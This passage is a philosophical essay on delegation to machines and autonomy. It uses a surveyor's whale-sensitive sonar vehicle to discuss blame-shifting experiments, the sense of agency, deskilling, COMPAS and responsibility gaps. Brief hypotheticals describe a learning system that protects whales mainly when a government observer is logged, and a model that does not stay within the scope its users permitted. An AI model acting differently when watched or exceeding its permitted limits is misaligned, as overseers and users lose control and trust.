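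*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports a similar benefit in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a probable loss for everyone. It also reviews contrary evidence. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people choosing an agent to divide money for them tended to pick the agents who would give away the least. Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

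The form of the instruction partly explains this conflict. A person can set a profit dial or pick a stingy agent without saying outright that she wants to be selfish, but she can't do this when programming the air conditioning, because she has to choose between on and off. However, people who wrote explicit rules for reporting the die roll also had to state what they wanted, and they still cheated more than people who reported the roll themselves.

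Deciding in advance may also remove different things in the two cases. A driver faces the temptation on every trip, and programming the car beforehand removes her from it. In the die game, six cents are just as attractive to someone writing a rule as to someone typing a report, so writing the rule early does little to weaken the temptation. But it may spare the person the discomfort of telling the lie herself. If this is right, deciding in advance improves conduct when people would mainly feel tempted at the moment of action, and worsens it when they would mainly feel restrained.

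This explanation fits the results, but the experiments weren't designed to test it. A new experiment could ask some people in the die game to write down beforehand what they will report for each face, and then to report in person. Comparing them with people who report without writing anything down first would show the effect of deciding early. Comparing them with people who give their rules to a program to carry out would show the additional effect of delegation.

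For Ana, the answer depends on what she would feel at the switch. In the earlier calculation, her rule beat live choice if she gave in to the bonus more than three times in ten, but this assumed that she was tempted only on Tuesday. If her wish for a complete map is just as strong on Monday evening, when she can't hear any whales, she may write it into the rule, and the vehicle would then act on it every time.

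### Who gets the blame

People may also delegate because others will blame them less. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students in Zurich. One student, the dictator, could divide 20 points equally or take nine for himself and give nine to a second player, leaving one point for each of the two receivers. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

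In the main version, with 144 students, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split himself. When he delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the second player. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated when somebody could punish them and only 17 per cent when nobody could. When other students played the game ten times, dictators delegated in 53 per cent of the first five rounds and 66 per cent of the last five.

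Bartling and Fischbacher also let some dictators delegate to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from a dictator whose die chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 from one who chose it himself. The die therefore reduced his punishment by about a third, while a human delegate reduced it by more than two-thirds. Ana's vehicle is more like the die than the human delegate in that punishing it would be pointless. But after a real accident people could blame the manufacturer, and nobody in the game had that role.

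The researchers propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Based on the students' choices in the main version, that probability was about 39 per cent before anyone moved. It rose to 40 per cent when the dictator delegated, and to 100 per cent when the second player chose unfairly. The dictator therefore accounts for about one of the 61 points, or less than 2 per cent of the rise, yet he received about a quarter of the punishment given to the two players. When the dictator delegated to a die, he bears all the responsibility under this measure, because chance can't be responsible, but receivers still punished him less than if he had made the choice himself.

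The measure predicts punishment better than the measures based on outcomes and intentions that Bartling and Fischbacher tried. But it leaves out the fact that the dictator could have guaranteed a fair split and chose not to, which the receivers seem to have cared about. Someone might make the same point about Ana at stage D, even if the system she launched was no more likely to injure a whale than the average surveyor.

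Receivers had to state beforehand how they would punish in every possible case, so their punishments were also standing rules. People who had just lost their points might have reacted differently. Punishment is also poor evidence of who controlled the outcome. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that a dictator could shift blame onto an intermediary who had only two unfair options to choose from. Receivers punished the intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose an unfair option directly.

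Having someone else announce a decision does not always help the decision maker. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When there was room for shifting blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. The researchers attribute this to the way spokespersons delivered the message.

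The punishment doesn't measure how autonomous the dictator was. If he delegated to get nine points and keep them, he gave up some control over the split. But the plan was still his, even though the receivers' leniency made it more profitable.

### How much in control people feel

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events the sense of agency. They often measure it indirectly, through a distortion in how people perceive time. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) asked nine people to watch a clock hand that turned once every 2.56 seconds and to press a key whenever they liked. A tone followed a quarter of a second later. People used the clock to judge when they had pressed the key or heard the tone. Compared with judging either event on its own, they placed the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone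 46 milliseconds earlier, so the two seemed 61 milliseconds closer together.

The researchers then made each person's hand twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, and the tone followed as before. This time the twitch and the tone seemed 58 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds a voluntary action to its effect, which they called intentional binding.

In another experiment, twelve other people pressed a key and heard a tone after varying delays. When the tone came 250 milliseconds after the key press, it seemed to come 97 milliseconds early. This shift fell to 35 milliseconds at a delay of 450 milliseconds and 11 at 650. When the delays came in random order, the shift was only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and vanished at the longer ones, so it depended partly on people knowing when to expect the tone.

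These delays are all shorter than a second, and the effect of delay changes with the method, so the results don't establish that an action removed in time feels less one's own, or that Ana's rule would hardly feel like hers after twelve hours. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* that binding has increased with delay in studies where people estimate the length of the interval directly instead of reading a clock.

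Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used direct time estimates to study an autopilot. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none particularly skilled at flying, supervised a simulated aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the next level, the system chose the heading. At the level above that, it also set the heading, and participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, they just watched. After each manoeuvre, they estimated the time between the command and a message about whether it had worked. After every nine manoeuvres, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

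The ratings fell, and the estimates grew longer at each step up in automation, which the researchers interpret as a weaker sense of agency. The comparison with full automation is doubtful because people who pressed no button had to time the interval from a green light and a sound. The other three levels are more informative because everybody pressed the same button and only the earlier steps differed. The third level is much like Ana's stage B, where the vehicle proposes and she approves. If her experience is similar, approving a proposal will feel less like her own doing than making the decision, even though the physical action is the same.

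The ratings, however, may only show that people noticed they were contributing less. The time estimates also don't quite fit the earlier work. Automation had no significant effect on them at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, but did at 1.5 and 2.25 seconds. Haggard and colleagues had found that binding almost disappeared at delays well short of those. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task. This is possible, but a study of thirteen people doing one task is not enough to establish it.

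Critics doubt that the measure reflects intention. Kong and colleagues had 43 people press a key themselves, have an experimenter push their finger down on it, or hear a tone. A tone followed each event, and people estimated the interval between the two. The estimates were no shorter for voluntary presses than for pushed ones, but both were shorter than the estimates for two tones. The researchers concluded that binding comes from predicting events and combining sensory information. They had not preregistered the study, and they enlarged the sample after the first 24 people showed no difference, so they used Bayesian analyses instead of standard significance tests.

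Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, came to the opposite conclusion using virtual reality. In their first experiment, 26 people pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. The average estimate of the interval before a tone was 271 milliseconds for pressing the button, 335 for watching the virtual hand and 308 for seeing the button move by itself. This contradicts an earlier experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, which found the same amount of binding whether people pressed the button or watched a virtual hand do it. But people moved their own hands only when they pressed the button, so movement alone, without intention, could explain the shorter estimates. Kong and colleagues included a pushed finger in their experiment to test this possibility.

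Researchers still disagree about whether binding measures the sense of agency. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a set of meta-analyses, calls it a reliable measure. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that binding can be just as strong without any intended action, and that any effect of intention is small. In a virtual-reality study, Mariano and colleagues (2026) found that people reported more agency when they moved actively than when someone or something moved them, whether or not an avatar copied their movements. Binding appeared only when the avatar copied them, and only at a delay of 200 milliseconds, so reported agency and binding can differ for the same movement.

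Asking people directly about their sense of agency avoids the problems with clocks. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes experiments in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. People also felt more agency when they had more options. So Ana may well feel less in control when she gives orders than when she works the switch herself.

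Even a perfect measure of this feeling would not measure her autonomy. Suppose that, without telling Ana, a technician has disconnected her switch at stage A and cuts the sonar himself each time she presses it. She feels fully in control, but she depends entirely on his willingness to go along with her. Conversely, the frail patient who directs a nurse may feel that she is doing very little, even though she makes the decision. A weak sense of agency could still harm autonomy indirectly. If Ana doesn't feel that the vehicle's actions are hers, she may stop checking them and so have less control over them.

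### Skill after repeated delegation

Operators who seldom control a system directly may be unable to understand what is happening and take over when the automation fails. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) gives the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 as possible examples. Some researchers think a weakened sense of agency is one cause. Lack of practice is another likely cause, and there is now some evidence for this from outside the laboratory.

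Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using software to spot growths during colonoscopies. The study compared only examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in about 22 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had only become used to the software watching for growths.

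The distinction between losing a skill and losing attention applies to other evidence too. The testers who approved more and more of a coding agent's dangerous commands as a session went on had probably stopped paying attention, since they can't have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like within an hour or so. Attention may come back after a warning or a rest, whereas a lost skill has to be learned again.

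Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without chatbots. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students with the ordinary chatbot failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had, but the result suggests that how a machine helps can matter as much as how often people use it.

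A doctor who misses more growths still knows that she wants to find them, so these results don't show whether delegation weakens the capacity for reflection that matters on Gerald Dworkin's account. To test this, a researcher could ask people like Ana every year how much of the map they would give up in a dozen difficult cases, before telling them what the system had chosen. If after ten years they could only guess at the system's answer, or had no view of their own to compare with it, delegation would have weakened that capacity as well as depriving them of practice.

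## Whose decision it is when others write the program or the system learns

So far Ana has either written her own rule or picked her own learning system. Most people who use a machine do neither, and instead run a program that somebody else wrote, often on a device that somebody else bought. If a programmer's intentions remain at work in her program, as Mindell holds, they are usually not the user's intentions. Mindell asks which people are in the system, and the answer may not include the user. Ana could then lose her self-rule even though human self-rule continued. A learning system raises a different doubt, because it may do things that no human decided.

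### One stop rule and four parties

Suppose the manufacturer sells the vehicle with a built-in stop rule. An engineer decided that the sonar should switch off for an hour whenever a calling whale seems too close, and made the distance adjustable. The regulator forbids any setting below one kilometre. Ana's employer bought the vehicle, set the distance to one kilometre to save time, and locked the setting. Ana, who would have chosen two kilometres, launches the vehicle at the site. A whale calls from 1.5 kilometres away, so the sonar stays on.

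| Party | What it decided | What Ana can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | That estimated distance triggers silence, and that silence lasts an hour | Ask for a different design in the next model |
| Regulator | That nobody may set less than one kilometre | Write to the regulator and argue for a higher minimum |
| Owner | That the distance is exactly one kilometre | Argue with her manager |
| User | Where and when to launch | Launch elsewhere, later or not at all |

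One way to find out whose decision this was is to ask whose change of mind beforehand would have changed the result. If the employer had come round to Ana's view, the sonar would have gone off. The same is true if the regulator had raised the minimum to two kilometres. If Ana had become twice as worried about whales, the sonar would have stayed on unless she had refused to launch. The employer therefore decided more about this whale than anybody else did. (The test can fail when several people decide together. If three managers voted unanimously for one kilometre, no single manager could have altered the result, yet between them they decided it.)

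People easily overlook those who design, launch and maintain a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, call this "sociotechnical blindness" and propose counting these people as part of the AI system. One of their examples is a program that buys shares in whichever company does best on criteria written into its code. If two companies tie, the program could ask its user which to buy, or its designers could have it pick the first alphabetically, the older company, or one at random. A user who never hears about the tie may own shares in Acme instead of Zenith only because a designer chose alphabetical order, and probably doesn't know there was anything to decide.

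Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, divides the decision to delegate to a machine into three levels. The user hands over the task on the spot, regulators approve the system for that kind of task, and developers "bind" it by setting its goal, choosing its data and testing it. Porter concludes that the system stands in for both the user and the developer, because it does the task in the user's place but how it does the task mainly represents the developer's decisions, within the regulator's limits. In her example, when Jacinta travels to the supermarket in her self-driving car, she is the reason the car is on the road, but the developers determine how it drives.

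This picture is more complicated when the owner is not the user. In another of Porter's examples, the manager of a care home brings in robots that help residents stand up, relieving the staff of heavy work. The manager delegates to the robots, which replace the staff. Ana's position with the locked vehicle is closer to the staff's than to the manager's. A person can delegate only a decision that was hers to make, and this one was never Ana's because her employer settled the distance before she saw the vehicle. Calling her the delegator would therefore overstate her autonomy.

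Ana still has some control, even though she did not choose the one-kilometre distance. Wood (2026) defends using weapons that run unsupervised, arguing that people can control them by setting limits beforehand. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Those who deploy it can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are indoors. Ana can likewise choose a month when few whales pass, or load a battery that lasts six hours instead of twenty-four. A good choice of month might protect more whales than a longer distance would.

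Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to narrow the range of outcomes, and "will-offloading" if the user merely defers to it. He thinks software that only gives advice is often will-offloading, because people who hear its recommendation first tend to adopt it, even when they make every final choice. On his view, Ana may therefore extend her will further by writing a rule for an unsupervised vehicle than by approving proposals at stage B.

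That seems right if she wrote the rule. But Wood mostly discusses people who both set a weapon's limits and deploy it, and the locked vehicle separates those roles. The vehicle extends the employer's will over the distance and Ana's over the month, and for the whale at 1.5 kilometres, the distance was what mattered.

### Rules a person could endorse

A person can live under somebody else's rule without becoming less self-governing. For Rubel and colleagues, a system fails to respect the autonomy of the people subject to it if they could not reasonably endorse its use on them. Those people don't have to like the result. A thief may hate the law against theft and still be able to see why people would agree to it.

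Their opening case is Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin charged with five crimes after a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing him, the judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. It uses information such as earlier arrests, employment, housing, criminal associates and age at first arrest, and it shows each risk as a bar. The company that made it summed this up as "big bars bad—little bars good". Loomis scored high on all three risks it covered.

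The formula was the company's property, so Loomis could read his bars but could not check how the program produced them. This made it hard for him to judge whether he could reasonably endorse the program's use. He might accept that a court should consider his earlier arrests but object if the program counted his friends' arrests nearly as heavily. If the judge relied on the bars, part of his judgement about Loomis came from people at the company who had never heard of the case.

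One reply is that laws and institutions also bind people by rules that others wrote, yet few people conclude that tax codes or traffic laws have taken away their self-rule. Sometimes people even want another person's judgement to replace their own. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates Raz's theory of authority with two farmers who both claim a field. They agree that they should divide it fairly but not on what fairness requires, so they go to an arbitrator. Telling them to divide it fairly would not help, because they need the arbitrator to do the reasoning for them and give a verdict that both will follow.

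The reply shows that people can govern themselves without writing every rule they live under, but not that every rule from outside is harmless. The farmers know who the arbitrator is and can each put their case. Citizens can usually read a law, argue about it in public, vote for people who promise to change it and challenge its use in court. Loomis did challenge the use of his scores, but Wisconsin's supreme court ruled against him in 2016.

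Ana has fewer of these protections. If the regulator publishes its one-kilometre minimum along with the evidence for it, she can treat the minimum much as she treats a speed limit. But she may not know what her employer's locked setting is, and if she finds out, she can complain only to a manager. Whether she could reasonably endorse the setting depends partly on the employer's reasons. She could accept good evidence that this sonar doesn't disturb whales beyond 800 metres as a reason, but probably not a wish to finish two days early.

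Real laws often lack the protections too. Many regulations are so obscure that few of the people they affect have read them, and some people who must obey a law have no vote. So a law and a manufacturer's setting differ in degree, and a well-run company that explained its settings and listened to complaints might do better than a bad legislature.

Ana can fully endorse a rule without having made the decision herself. Suppose the regulator raises the minimum to two kilometres, and she reads the evidence and agrees. Nobody is imposing anything she objects to, and Dworkin would have little reason to call her less autonomous. But the regulator's staff decided how close is too close. If they had settled on three kilometres, the vehicle would have gone quiet at three, whatever Ana thought. Although she can no longer complain that others are ruling her, her agreement does not give her back a part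 in the decision.

### What the chess program shows

In all these cases, a person's decision settled what the vehicle would do about the whale at 1.5 kilometres. With a learning system, there may be no such person. According to Porter, human instructions determine in advance what a washing machine does, but only partly determine what a learning system does. The developers create a system that can work out the rest, and what it does may surprise them.

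Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, uses chess programs to argue that such machines are agents in their own right. She rejects the claim that programmers make all of a machine's decisions in advance, leaving none to the machine. A chess program registers the position of the pieces, works out which moves the rules allow, and calculates which is the most promising. It plays far better than the people who wrote it, who would have no chance against a world champion. If they had decided its moves, it could play no better than they do. Misselhorn concludes that nobody can attribute a particular move to the programmers.

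She admits that this is a point about what people can know, since the software still determines every move even though the programmers cannot predict the moves once the program is running. But she replies that if the laws of nature determined everything people do, still nobody could predict and control human conduct, and being determined in this way would not stop people from being agents.

The argument refutes the claim that programmers choose the moves. The claim that the machine chooses them as a person does would need more support, and Misselhorn doesn't make that claim. She uses "autonomy" only in the sense that applies to machines, and she ascribes to such machines at most a "functional" kind of moral agency, without consciousness or free will, so they don't gain the self-rule that a human player has. She also thinks this agency depends on human interpretation. If humanity died out,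 a chatbot designed to help people in distress would no longer count as a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret what appeared on its screen.

The chess example also leaves out what matters most at stage D, the choice of how to balance competing goals. Everyone agrees on what winning at chess is, so the program only has to find the means. A player who lets it choose her moves gives up the pleasure and skill of playing, but it pursues exactly the result she wanted. Ana wants as much map and as little harm as possible, so her system has to find the means and also decide how much harm to accept for more map. A chess program would be in the same position if its owner asked it to win while being kind to beginners, and it had to decide how many games to give up to spare their feelings.

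Johnson and Verdicchio would answer that people still set the limits. They point out that anybody can predict that a robot vacuum cleaner won't climb the walls, because it has no parts for climbing, even though nobody can predict where it will go next. They argue that the same holds for machines that learn. When Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter, it picked up racial slurs from other users. The content of its tweets was a surprise, but it didn't learn to do other kinds of things, such as use internet banking.

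This is true, but people objected to what the tweets said. An outcome is still somebody's decision only as far as the limits people set determine it. If Ana's learning system can only switch the sonar on and off, she can be sure that it won't ram a whale, but she has decided very little about how close to a whale the sonar will run.

Misselhorn thinks people should not leave some decisions to machines, even machines that follow the rules well. Her example is killing in war. She assumes for the sake of argument that the laws of war sometimes make killing permissible, but argues that they never make it a moral duty. When rules permit an act without requiring it, they don't settle whether to do it, so somebody has to make that decision and take responsibility for it.

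Her point about permission also applies outside war, though with much less at stake. The regulator permits Ana's employer to run the sonar when a whale is 1.5 kilometres away, but doesn't require it. A surveyor operating the sonar could therefore turn it off without breaking the law. The locked setting turns the permission into an instruction, so the vehicle will keep the sonar running every time, and no one will consider whether to turn it off in a particular case where the law allows it to run.

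### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. This is fair as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes, because the operator then has enough control to answer for the consequences. But Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for it. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that no one will be responsible for some harms.

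Johnson and Verdicchio discuss one of Matthias's examples, the robot dog AIBO. The dog tries out different gaits and learns that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias considers this development unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. In their view, releasing a robot that can harm people is a human act, and those who release it are responsible for the consequences.

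The two sides are describing the accident at different levels of detail. Perhaps no one could have foreseen that this toy dog would start galloping to save its battery. But anyone could foresee that a heavy toy moving around a home might hit a child, and a designer needs to know only that much to fit a bumper. If people can be responsible for a harm they could foresee only in general terms, the responsibility gap is much narrower than Matthias thought. If they must also foresee how the harm will come about, the gap is wide, but similar gaps arise in many ordinary cases, such as when a real dog knocks over a child its owner could not have identified in advance.

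Ana's learning system goes quiet for approaching whales mainly when its log lists a government observer. She could not be expected to guess this, but she can be at fault for not testing the system, because she could be expected to know that training on other people's surveys may have taught it something besides concern for whales. It is harder to say how much testing is enough, and a responsibility gap might remain for harms that even careful tests would have missed.

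Matthias has since placed more emphasis on power. According to The Irish Times (2023), he now says that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This problem differs from the one he raised in 2004. A company that can ignore the rules may know what its machine will do and still escape responsibility because nobody can hold it to account.

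### Whether choosing to deploy is enough

Porter accepts that people sometimes lack both control and foresight when a learning system does harm, but she denies that this excuses them. She gives the example of a drunk driver, who has little control over the car when she hits a child but is responsible because she chose to drink and then to drive. Porter argues that, in the same way, anyone who helps decide to hand a task to an autonomous system is open to moral appraisal for what it does, as if they had done it themselves.

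Starting something does not by itself make a person responsible for everything that follows. As Porter notes, someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. A person who delegates to a system also authorises it to act in her place, so it acts in her name.

People can be open to appraisal for a harm without being to blame for it. Porter holds that they are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify imposing the risk on others. Suppose Ana tests the learning system carefully, and it then injures a whale in a way nobody foresaw. The injury is attributable to her, to the developers and to the regulator who approved the system. She may be blameless if the survey will help to warn coastal towns of tsunamis, but she may be to blame despite her careful tests if its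 only use is to decorate a client's brochure.

Porter's principle is a persuasive way to make sure somebody answers for what happened to the whale, but it gives little support to the claim that Ana decided it. The principle treats the consequences as if the person had acted herself, though Porter says plainly that the person did not. Treating them this way is enough to hold Ana responsible, because responsibility concerns what others may fairly hold against her, but self-rule depends on what she actually decided.

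How much Ana decided depends heavily on what she knew. Suppose trials on recordings of 1,000 whales show that the system leaves the sonar on for 30 whales that come within a kilometre. If Ana reads the results and launches, she has decided to accept about three such cases in a hundred. She doesn't know which whales they will be, but she has decided about whales in general, much as she would by writing a rule. If there were no trials, she still decides to launch, but she decides almost nothing about whales, since the system might fail three times in a hundred or thirty. Porter, who separates known risks from this kind of uncertainty, would attribute the injured whale to Ana in both cases, and might well blame her more in the second, even though she decided less.

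Even with the trials, Ana might misunderstand what she was accepting. If the 30 whales were all mothers who call softly when a calf is near, she probably would not have agreed to launch had she known, even though the failure rate was what she expected. Someone who accepts a failure rate accepts only what they understood about the failures.

Wood's argument has the same limit. He holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where each bullet lands, and uses that control negligently and criminally. That is a sensible view for a court to take, but the shooter decided nothing about the person half a mile away whom the bullet hits. If this counts as control, a person can have full control over a machine without having any say in what it does to anybody. Wood also excludes systems that keep learning after deployment, because he assumes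 throughout that humans have ultimate control over the program. His argument could cover a system at stage D only if the system stopped learning before the launch and Ana understood it well enough to limit what it might do.

People can also attach liability to somebody who had no real part in the decision. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a "responsibility advisor" for autonomous weapons, in which the operator accepts responsibility for the mission by entering his name and duty number. Misselhorn doubts that pressing a button can make him responsible. The operator depends on information from the system he is supposed to check, can hardly stay alert for hours, and would bear all the responsibility while the programmers bore none. He may have accepted responsibility without meeting the conditions for having it. Danaher cites M. C. Elish's term for the result, a "moral crumple zone", in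 which people blame a machine's user for harm even though she had no say in designing the machine to prevent it. The safety driver in the Uber car may have been partly in this position.

If Ana's employer made her sign such a form for the locked vehicle, the employer could name her as responsible when a whale died, but she would still be unable to change the one-kilometre distance.

Someone can also have control over a decision and deny responsibility for it. Danaher takes the term "agency laundering" from an earlier article by Rubel, Castro and Pham, who use it for cases in which someone hides her own responsibility by passing a decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, whose software let advertisers target antisemitic groups. The company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the complexity of the system. Yet it had built that system,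 controlled its use and earned money from it. The dictators in the blame experiments similarly gained by letting somebody else make an unfair choice. A powerful party may therefore claim to have found a gap in responsibility because the gap is useful to it.

### Leaving tragic choices to a machine

Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them, but Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome them. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, so a person does something wrong whichever she chooses. His standard example is a doctor who can save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one but not both. Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist, arguing either that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible or that a closer look at the consequences will always favour one side. Danaher follows Lisa Tessman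 and Bernard Williams in thinking that neither argument adequately accounts for how such choices feel to the people who make them.

People cope with tragic choices in three ways, according to Danaher. They pretend the choice wasn't tragic, they hand it to somebody else, or they make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at horrifying material so that users don't have to, and many moderators find the work traumatic. A machine can make the decision without suffering. But Danaher thinks people get the full benefit only if they also accept that the choice was not theirs to make and that nobody needs to carry the guilt.

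The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that a person who chooses to delegate loses no responsibility for the result. Hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget between treatments should be as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher gives three answers. First, a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not, just as the farmers are right to go to an arbitrator whatever he decides. Second, people should be slow to blame anyone who faces a tragic choice. Third, he doubts that the managers should have carried the guilt even without the machine, since every division of the money would have wronged somebody.

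These answers support going easier on the managers, but they don't show that the managers governed themselves by stepping aside. Danaher argues for giving up some self-rule in these cases because exercising it hurts and does little good. He grants that moral "muscles" may weaken if people delegate too readily, and he limits his proposal to tragic choices and to reliable systems that address the moral trade-offs.

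The limits matter because few choices are tragic in Danaher's sense. Choosing between whales and a map usually isn't, since Ana can go quiet and survey the gap next month, and she should. The choice is closer to tragic if the map is for a tsunami warning, the ship leaves tomorrow, and the gap may hide the fault that will one day cause a flood in a town. Ana might then reasonably prefer not to choose between the calf and the town, but this is also when her values matter most. Delegating the easy cases would reduce her autonomy less, but Danaher's argument doesn't apply to them.

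A lottery would also spare her the choice. Danaher considers three sailors on a raft that can hold only two. Drawing lots is quick and doesn't rank anybody's life, and he agrees that public bodies should use lotteries more often. The sailors also keep much of their autonomy if all three agree to draw lots, because each knows the odds and has accepted them. Danaher prefers a machine when people want reasons to be given some weight, such as in dividing money among hospitals. But a machine may weigh those reasons in a way that the people affected would reject, which cannot happen with a fair draw.

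The biggest problem with Danaher's proposal is secrecy. Some defenders of algorithms say that a formula forces people to face trade-offs they would rather ignore. The COMPAS scores became the standard example after journalists reported in 2016 that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Later work showed that no scoring system can generally satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Danaher concedes that making such trade-offs explicit could make tragic choices more painful. He answers that designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without showing how much weight each one gets, which may sometimes be better for tragic choices.

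It may be better for the person who would otherwise have to choose. For somebody like Loomis it is worse, because he cannot judge whether he could reasonably endorse a weighing that nobody will show him. Danaher himself requires that people be confident that the system engages with the trade-offs, but this is hard to check if its weighing is hidden. He suggests public discussion before anyone delegates, and an insurance fund to compensate people whom the system harms. The discussion would give those people some say in advance. But a patient's family may want more than money. They may want a person to explain why he died, and under this arrangement no one would owe them an explanation.

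### A model that does not stay within its scope

Suppose an AI company tests a new model before releasing it, finds that it does not reliably stay within the limits of what people have permitted it to do, and cancels the release.

This failure differs from anything in Ana's survey so far. Her learning system may strike a balance she dislikes, but she has been able to assume that it stays within the limits she gave it. Johnson and Verdicchio's vacuum cleaner stays off the walls because it cannot climb them. An AI agent that can run commands and use other software can do many things, and if only an instruction keeps it from doing some of them, the limit holds only when the agent follows the instruction. In that case, a user who writes "change nothing outside this folder" has decided less than she thinks. For the same reason, Ana can rely more on a six-hour battery than on an instruction to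 come home after six hours.

Cancelling the release is plainly a human decision, which fits the view that people remain responsible for what they release. The company makes this decision without the people who might have used the model, although they would have given it tasks and set its scope. The company can make an informed decision because it has tested the model and knows something about how it fails. A company that released the same model untested would be at least as responsible for the results, but would have decided much less about them.
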